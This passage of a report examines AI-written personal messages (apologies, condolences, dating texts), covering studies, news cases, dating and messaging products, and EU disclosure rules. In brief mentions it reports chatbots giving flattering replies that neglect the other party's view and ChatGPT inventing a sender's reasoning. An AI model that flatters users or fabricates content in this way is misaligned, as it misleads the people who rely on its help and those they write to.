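| Recommends you a romantic partner | 5.55 | 5.82 |
| Writes supportive messages when you need them | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Writes you a birthday card | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Writes you a poem | 5.14 | 4.61 |
| Writes about their feelings on the friendship | 4.84 | 4.78 |
| Writes you a gratitude letter | 3.90 | 3.37 |
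| Chooses your birthday gift | 3.80 | 3.27 |
| Writes you a song | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Recommends a news story | 2.85 | 2.62 |

The exact order of the acts means little, because only 10 to 16 people rated each one and each average could easily be a point too high or too low. This is probably why people seemed to accept help with a song but not with a poem. The broader pattern is more reliable. People objected more to help with acts that called for sincere effort and with acts that depended on personal judgment, and each of these mattered separately. Together they explained about 11% of the differences between ratings, so most of the variation came from other things, such as the participants' own tastes.

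People who objected to AI help for an act also tended to object to help from strangers online (the correlation was 0.81). The gap between the two was widest for supportive messages. That would fit Rubin and colleagues' finding that people particularly want caring words to come from a person, but the groups are too small to be sure. This was a 2023 conference paper, so its participants probably answered before ChatGPT existed, and their objections probably didn't come from seeing too many chatbot messages.

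Students in Yu's *Navigating Heartbreak in the AI Era* were more tolerant. Yu surveyed 154 college students on whether they would rather break up online (72) or in person (82), and interviewed 20. The survey didn't mention AI, so the findings about AI come only from the interviews. Most interviewees did not oppose using ChatGPT in emotional situations. One said a boy who uses it to express his love is like a boy who asks his best friend for help. Others called the practice dishonest or said that what AI writes is empty.

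The paper is about breakup letters, but the video Yu showed the interviewees was about an apology. In it, a boy asks ChatGPT to write an email begging his girlfriend's forgiveness, and she forgives him. Interviewees may well have judged the email more kindly because they had just watched it succeed. One of them found the letter warm and sincere but said it contained nothing particular to the couple, a weakness it shares with John's apology. Yu also suggests that men were more easily moved by AI letters than women were, but 20 interviews are far too few to support that.

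Sarah Newman, who works on art and education at Harvard University's metaLAB, suggested to ABC News that people who are unsure about using AI imagine using it for their wedding vows and ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling their partner. This test would catch most deception, but it wouldn't protect senders who disclose their AI use from the harsh judgments that Claessens and colleagues found.

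### People for whom the help matters most

Objections to AI help usually assume that the sender could have written the message without it. Some people could not, or could do so only with great effort and embarrassment. The exceptions usually made for second-language couples and people with dyslexia are based more on argument than on research with these groups.

In 2022, Goodman and colleagues had 19 adults with dyslexia try LaMPost, a prototype that used a language model to outline, rewrite and suggest changes to their emails. Participants liked having it rewrite passages and write subject lines. The models of the time were not accurate enough for people who may struggle to spot mistakes in the output, but newer ones are far better. Knowing that the tool used AI did not affect how well participants felt they could express themselves. Participants in the postcard study, by contrast, felt only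 a weak sense of ownership, although LaMPost's users began with something of their own to say.

Jang and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic adults ask a GPT-4 chatbot, and a person posing as a chatbot, about their own social difficulties at work. The participants strongly preferred the GPT-4 chatbot, and the paper's title quotes the phrase "It's the only thing I can trust". But a coach who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. An autistic man who asks a chatbot how to word a difficult text to his sister may also get a mixture of relief and questionable advice, and he may be less able than the coach to tell which advice is questionable.

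The argument for AI help is probably strongest for second-language couples, since without translation there may be no message at all. The public seems to accept AI translation. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 29% of US adults said they would not consider having AI translate a text, while 52% would not consider having it write an email. *How People Use ChatGPT* also found that translation was among the local needs ChatGPT met in the four countries studied. Personal disclosures in that study were less often in the country's dominant language, so at least some people seem to confide in a chatbot in one language while living much of their lives in another.

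But these figures are about translation in general. A study of couples would need to test, for instance, whether a wife who reads her husband's Portuguese through an AI feels she knows him. The AI can also soften his tone as it translates, so she might never learn that he is sarcastic. However, both partners usually know they are using a translator, so there is little guilt about hiding it or shock at finding out.

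People with these needs are also a minority of those who use AI to write. According to the subtitle of YouGov's article, the users are mostly not the least confident writers. A recipient who learns only that AI was involved therefore can't assume that the sender was struggling. John's readers often guessed that he was, but his warmth rating was still low. He never gave a reason for using AI. A sender with dyslexia could give one, but would have to disclose the dyslexia to someone who may not have known.

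### Cases in the news

The public cases are the least representative evidence, because they usually reach the news after someone discovers that AI wrote a message. If a woman likes her husband's ChatGPT letter and never asks about it, her case won't make the news.

Olivia Tai's project is a partial exception, because it collects cases that nobody has discovered. She puts out a box for anonymous notes in public places, under a sign that reads "Everyone has an AI secret", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026. She has done this more than a dozen times in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Denver, and The News International reports that she has collected 400 secrets. One note reads, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Another person used AI to win an argument and wrote, "not proud, but I won."

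The notes show that some people let AI handle all the texting in a relationship, as in the Claude records, and that they can do so without the other person knowing. The notes can't show how common this is or how most users feel about it. Tai calls the collection a confession box, so people who see nothing wrong with AI-written messages have little reason to contribute. Nobody can check the notes, either, and some passers-by may have made up or embellished what they wrote.

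The best-known case of an AI-written condolence message came from an institution. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about looking after one another. The student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, reported that a line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Students were angry, and the office apologised. The students had no close relationship with the senders, and official condolences are rarely heartfelt, so their anger suggests that people expect human effort after a death even from an administrator.

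The Vanderbilt email became a scandal partly because its senders disclosed their use of AI in a line at the bottom. Without that line, most students would probably have taken it for an ordinary official message and soon forgotten it.

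## What the evidence means for assistants sold for personal and emotional writing

In February 2023, administrators who wanted ChatGPT's help with a condolence email had to open a separate website. By late 2026, people can get similar help inside the app where they are writing to a friend or a date. Companies that sell these assistants have to decide how much of the message the software writes, what it asks the user first and what the recipient learns about its use. The research is relevant to most of those decisions.

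### What is on sale

People who use AI in their dating lives most often ask an ordinary chatbot to draft their messages or interpret the ones they receive, according to ABC News. The makers of ChatGPT and Gemini encourage this with TikTok posts that promote the chatbots' relationship advice.

Other companies build the help into software that people already write in. Apple, Google and Samsung offer rewriting tools in their phones or email. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* introduced a tool that rewords a message the user has started, in styles such as professional, funny or supportive. The trade site WABetaInfo suggested using it to offer comfort. Seven months later, WhatsApp (2026) announced that the tool could also draft a whole reply from the conversation, so users no longer have to start the message themselves.

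The dating app Hinge has stopped short of that. Its Prompt Feedback comments on the short answers in a profile but makes "no auto-rewrites", according to *How Prompt Feedback Helps You Get Unstuck While Keeping Your Voice* (Kwok and Vanderbilt, 2025). In December 2025, Hinge launched Convo Starters, which suggests topics when someone likes a photo or an answer (Hinge, 2025). If the photo shows a pasta restaurant, the tip might be to swap pasta recipes, according to Hinge's *What are Convo Starters*. Hinge (2026) advises daters to think of AI as "your wingman, not your ghostwriter."

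Hinge and Tinder, both owned by Match Group, have taken different approaches to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Hinge's chief executive at the time wanted to limit AI to coaching, whereas Tinder had a chatbot that could write messages to potential matches. Match Group promises in its principles for generative AI (*Powering Dating Connections with Responsible Generative AI*) to enhance "individual expression and the authenticity of human connections", and evidently thinks both designs do so.

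Stand-alone apps go furthest. Rizz users upload a screenshot of a chat and get replies to send. The company promises that "you'll always sound like yourself, but with a splash of extra charm". One of its founders told the Associated Press in *Got Rizz?* that the app also suggests a strategy, and it has had millions of downloads since 2022. A newer competitor, Rizzly, sums up its method as "Copy. Send. Win." After three free days it costs $9.99 a week, or about $520 a year. Both companies also recommend their apps for texting friends.

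| Product | What the user supplies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Writing Help, 2025 | The start of a message | Several rewordings |
| WhatsApp Writing Help, since March 2026 | The conversation so far | A drafted reply |
| Hinge Prompt Feedback | A written profile answer | Advice on improving it |
| Hinge Convo Starters | A like for someone's photo or answer | Up to three topics to raise |
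| Rizz | A screenshot of a chat or profile | Suggested replies and a strategy |
| Rizzly | A screenshot and a choice of tone | Three replies in under three seconds |

Rizz and Rizzly both say their software learns the user's humour and vocabulary. It may well do so, but in the postcard study that kind of training didn't make people feel significantly more like the authors. A match on a dating app also has nothing to compare the user's style with until the first date.

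### An advertisement that Google withdrew

The public response to a Google advertisement shows how people can react to this kind of help. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran a television advertisement for Gemini called "Dear Sydney", in which a father helps his daughter write to her hero, the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. According to Fortune (2024), he asks Gemini for a letter that says how inspiring McLaughlin-Levrone is and mentions that his daughter plans to break the hurdler's world record. He adds, "She says sorry, not sorry."

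Some viewers objected on social media to Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement for Gemini. Shelly Palmer, a professor at Syracuse University, wrote that the father "is not encouraging his daughter to learn to express herself", according to TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot*. Google at first defended the advertisement, saying Gemini could provide "a starting point, thought starter, or early draft". A week after the first broadcast, the company dropped it from its Olympics rotation (Webster, 2024, *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*).

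The father's prompt already contained the joke and the plan to break the record, the parts that only this girl would have written. Together they would have made a short and rather charming letter. Gemini could add mostly praise, which any admirer could have supplied. Google's defence described something closer to coaching than to what the father asked for.

The company said the advertisement had tested well before it aired, which need not conflict with the backlash. Test viewers probably judged a pleasant story about a father and daughter, while the critics thought about what the child was missing. People who complain online are also not a representative sample of viewers, so the episode is better evidence of the risk to a company's reputation than of what most people find acceptable.

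### Choices in the design

An assistant can draft a message immediately or ask the sender questions first. Users seem to prefer immediate drafts. In the gratitude study, suggested wording was easier to use than questions, though it weakened people's sense that the text was theirs. Questions also make the sender recall what happened, and a good apology depends largely on describing that accurately. Some of the couples who tested a chat app during arguments had no patience for long suggestions, and would presumably have even less for a series of questions. Asking first therefore suits a condolence letter better than a text sent during an argument.

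The case for starting from the sender's own words is stronger. In the study of political opinions, AI changed readers' impressions of the writer about half as much when it worked from a full draft as when it worked from notes. There is also demand for this kind of help. Hinge reports that among its Gen Z daters who use AI, 52% use it to "vibe-check" messages before sending them, so they already have a message to check.

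A tool that reads the conversation, as WhatsApp's now can, has an advantage over one given only a request because it can respond to what the friend wrote. Suggestions of that kind did better in the political chat rooms. But a chat history seldom shows what John was thinking when he proposed his changes, so the software has to leave that out or make it up, as ChatGPT did. A more careful tool could leave a blank for John to fill in, though nobody seems to have tested this.

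WhatsApp and Rizzly both offer several versions to choose from, but in the postcard study, picking one of three texts did not make people feel significantly more like its author than accepting the only one on offer. How polished the versions are may matter more than how many there are. In The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*, a writer who sometimes uses suggested replies with a partner and friends felt worse about them the further they were from what the writer would have typed. The feeling went away when the suggestion was "thank you" and the writer meant only "thank you".

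Plain wording should therefore misrepresent the sender less, and it may also attract less suspicion, since readers doubt warm AI text more than hostile AI text. But it doesn't help a recipient who would want to know that AI was involved, because it makes the AI harder to notice. An assistant that writes plainly may also be harder to sell. When researchers selected the versions that misrepresented writers' opinions least, the writers liked the AI text less.

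Reminding users to edit is the easiest safeguard to add and probably the weakest, given that pop-up warnings had no reliable effect on people writing political paragraphs. Hinge avoids the problem with Convo Starters, which suggests topics instead of messages. Someone who sees "Ask about their favorite restaurant" still has to write the question. In early tests, 35% of daters said the feature made them more confident about reaching out, and people sent more comments. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a tool can get people writing without supplying the text.

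Hinge also says that likes with a comment are twice as likely to lead to a date, which is why it built the feature. That comparison probably overstates the effect of commenting. People are more likely to write to someone they are keen on or have something in common with, so prompting everybody to comment would not double the number of dates.

Coaching can also interfere with a person's voice. Kwok and Vanderbilt admit that early versions of Prompt Feedback sometimes softened a joke, or told people to add more "when understatement was the point". A dater who follows that advice sounds less like himself, even though he typed every word.

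With automatic labels, every recipient would learn that AI was used, even if the sender wouldn't have admitted it. But everyone who used the tool would face the disclosure penalty, including people who used it to change very little, because a short label can't easily distinguish a reworded sentence from a whole letter. If only some apps labelled their messages, AI-written messages from other apps would look more human than before. A note that the sender controls could explain what the AI did, for example that it helped with the wording of a letter the sender had drafted. Even so, people in the experiments by Claessens and colleagues thought less of a sender who was completely open about using AI only for ideas and feedback on an apology. A company can justify labels by saying that recipients want to know, but it has little basis for telling senders that being open will benefit them.

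A company could make its software refuse to write vows, apologies and condolences. That would be hardest on people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language, and most other people would open a different chatbot. Complying without comment also has drawbacks, as the regretted messages in Claude's records suggest. The software could instead ask one question before it writes. Sarah Newman's test, whether you would be comfortable telling the recipient that you used AI, would fit in a pop-up. Users may ignore it as they ignored the other warnings, but those were about changes that often made the writer look better, whereas this one would remind senders of something they stand to lose.

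After a quarrel, it might be more useful for an assistant to ask the user how the other person saw it. The flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to neglect that person's view. No one has shown that asking one question would correct this, but it would be easy to try.

### The same apology, written two ways

Suppose John asks two assistants for help after the bad meeting. He types "apologise to my friend about the meeting" into the first, and it returns the message from the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues. He sends it unchanged, and the whole process takes half a minute.

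The other assistant responds to the same request by asking John which of his changes he would take back, what the meeting was like for his friend, and what he means to do now. John thinks about it, then writes (the details are invented): "I talked you into moving the food stalls and then sat there while people shouted at you about it. I'm sorry. I'll tell the committee it was my idea." The assistant only fixes a typo.

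By Lazare's standard, the coached apology is better because it names the harm and the ghostwritten one doesn't, but the friend won't necessarily receive it better. If the friend never thinks of AI, Zhu and Molnar's findings imply no penalty for either message, since their unprompted readers rated an AI user as highly as a human writer. The friend's reaction would then depend only on the text, and the ghostwritten message scored so high for warmth when unlabeled that a coached one could hardly score higher. No study has compared the two. If John writes bluntly, his own version could do worse.

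The predictions differ more if the friend finds out. JT lost a little over half as much trust when AI helped him refine his social media post as when AI wrote it alone. If apologies follow the same pattern, coaching would remove nearly half of the penalty. Some would probably remain, given what Claessens and colleagues found about ideas and feedback. But readers in those experiments didn't know the sender, and nobody told them that the sender had answered questions from the AI. Some friends might even count the coaching in John's favour, as Kelly did when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her.

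The friend might also phone and ask John what he thinks went wrong. He will already have worked out an answer if he used the coaching assistant, but he may have to start from nothing if he used the ghostwriting one. No experiment has tested this with apologies. The studies also don't show whether the friendship is any better a year later, or whether John apologises more readily the next time.

### Who gains from hidden use and who pays

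Senders benefit considerably when recipients don't know that AI wrote a message. Zhu and Molnar's readers rated Alex, the sender, more than a standard deviation higher when they knew nothing about the email's source than when they knew that a chatbot had written it. A company that labelled its customers' messages as AI-written would therefore have a much less attractive product than a competitor that didn't, so no company has much reason to go first. Rizzly tells its users, "You don't see the AI. You just see replies that work." It means that they needn't choose between the models it runs on, but the description applies even more to recipients, who see only the reply.

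Subscriptions add another conflict, because an app that charges by the week loses income when customers learn to write their own replies. Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem, since Claude's users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations that put their judgment at risk. Rizzly says Claude is one of the three models it uses.

The drawbacks fall on people other than the user. Recipients may credit the sender with thought he didn't put into the message. Their own messages can also end up in the tool, because someone who uploads a chat to Rizz or Rizzly hands over both sides of it. Rizzly says it deletes screenshots within 30 days and doesn't train AI on them, but the other person can't object to an upload she doesn't know about. Hinge sends photos, pronouns and profile answers to OpenAI to generate its tips, but lets the people on those profiles opt out.

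Undisclosed AI use also harms people who write their own messages, because readers who begin to suspect AI can't tell which messages were written without it. Each person who hides their use adds slightly to the suspicion that everyone faces.

A dating app has more reason to care about this than a stand-alone tool, because the recipient is also its customer. Hinge reports that 72% of its daters are more likely to consider someone whose like includes a message. If software wrote all those messages, recipients could learn little from them about the sender's interest and might stop answering. This may be part of why Hinge chose coaching. But Tinder depends on recipients just as much and let its chatbot write messages, so this incentive is evidently not enough on its own.

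Defenders of these tools can argue that senders are adults who may get their words wherever they like, and that a clear message often serves the recipient better than what the sender would have written alone. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner quoted by ABC News, would much rather get an AI-written farewell from someone she had dated a few times than hear nothing. In the gun debate experiment, the person reading the reworded messages benefited most. But Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student, told the same ABC reporter that she wouldn't reply to a potential partner if she knew AI was writing the messages.

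The defence works well for a message ending things after three dates, when the recipient mainly needs to know that it is over. It works less well for an apology, because John's friend will use it to decide whether to trust him again, and the label experiments suggest that she might decide differently if she knew how he had written it. John is free to choose his words, but that doesn't settle whether he may mislead her about them. A message can also be clear without its sender hiding that he had help. A company can help people write difficult messages, and do them and their friends some good, without selling that help as a way to pass for a better writer.

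### Which rules apply

Few rules cover private messages that people send under their own names. Hinge's AI principles tell daters not to use AI-generated images, audio or video in their profiles to misrepresent themselves or their intentions, but don't mention text. A misleading AI portrait therefore clearly breaks the rules, while having ChatGPT write a month of messages may not. Hinge does ask daters to be open and sincere and lets them report suspected misuse of AI, but a match would have to suspect the messages first.

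In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies and some users to disclose certain uses of AI since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it applies. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, but they are clear that people using AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the article. John could therefore send his apology from Lisbon without disclosing that he used ChatGPT. The duty to label AI text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and private correspondence doesn't count as published.

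The company that makes the chatbot must add a machine-readable mark to the text its system generates and offer people who may be exposed to that text a way to detect it. Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission exempts spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Recipients draw a similar line between light and heavy help.

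John's friend will seldom learn from the marks that he used AI. They needn't be visible, so she would check for them only if she already suspected the message. A mark hidden in a file's data disappears when John copies the words into a text message, and one hidden in the choice of words needs more text than a forty-word apology provides. The Commission requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible. If a check succeeded, she would learn that AI had generated or altered the text, but probably not whether John had spent ten seconds on it or an hour.

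The rules are stricter when the software sends the messages itself. The Commission says developers must design AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. It gives managing correspondence as an example of such a task. A message that a person has properly reviewed and sent himself is exempt, but being able to review it is not enough. BroApp, with its twelve ready-made texts, would not have counted as AI. A modern version that composed affectionate messages, sent them and answered the replies would probably have to tell the girlfriend in its first text that it was an AI.
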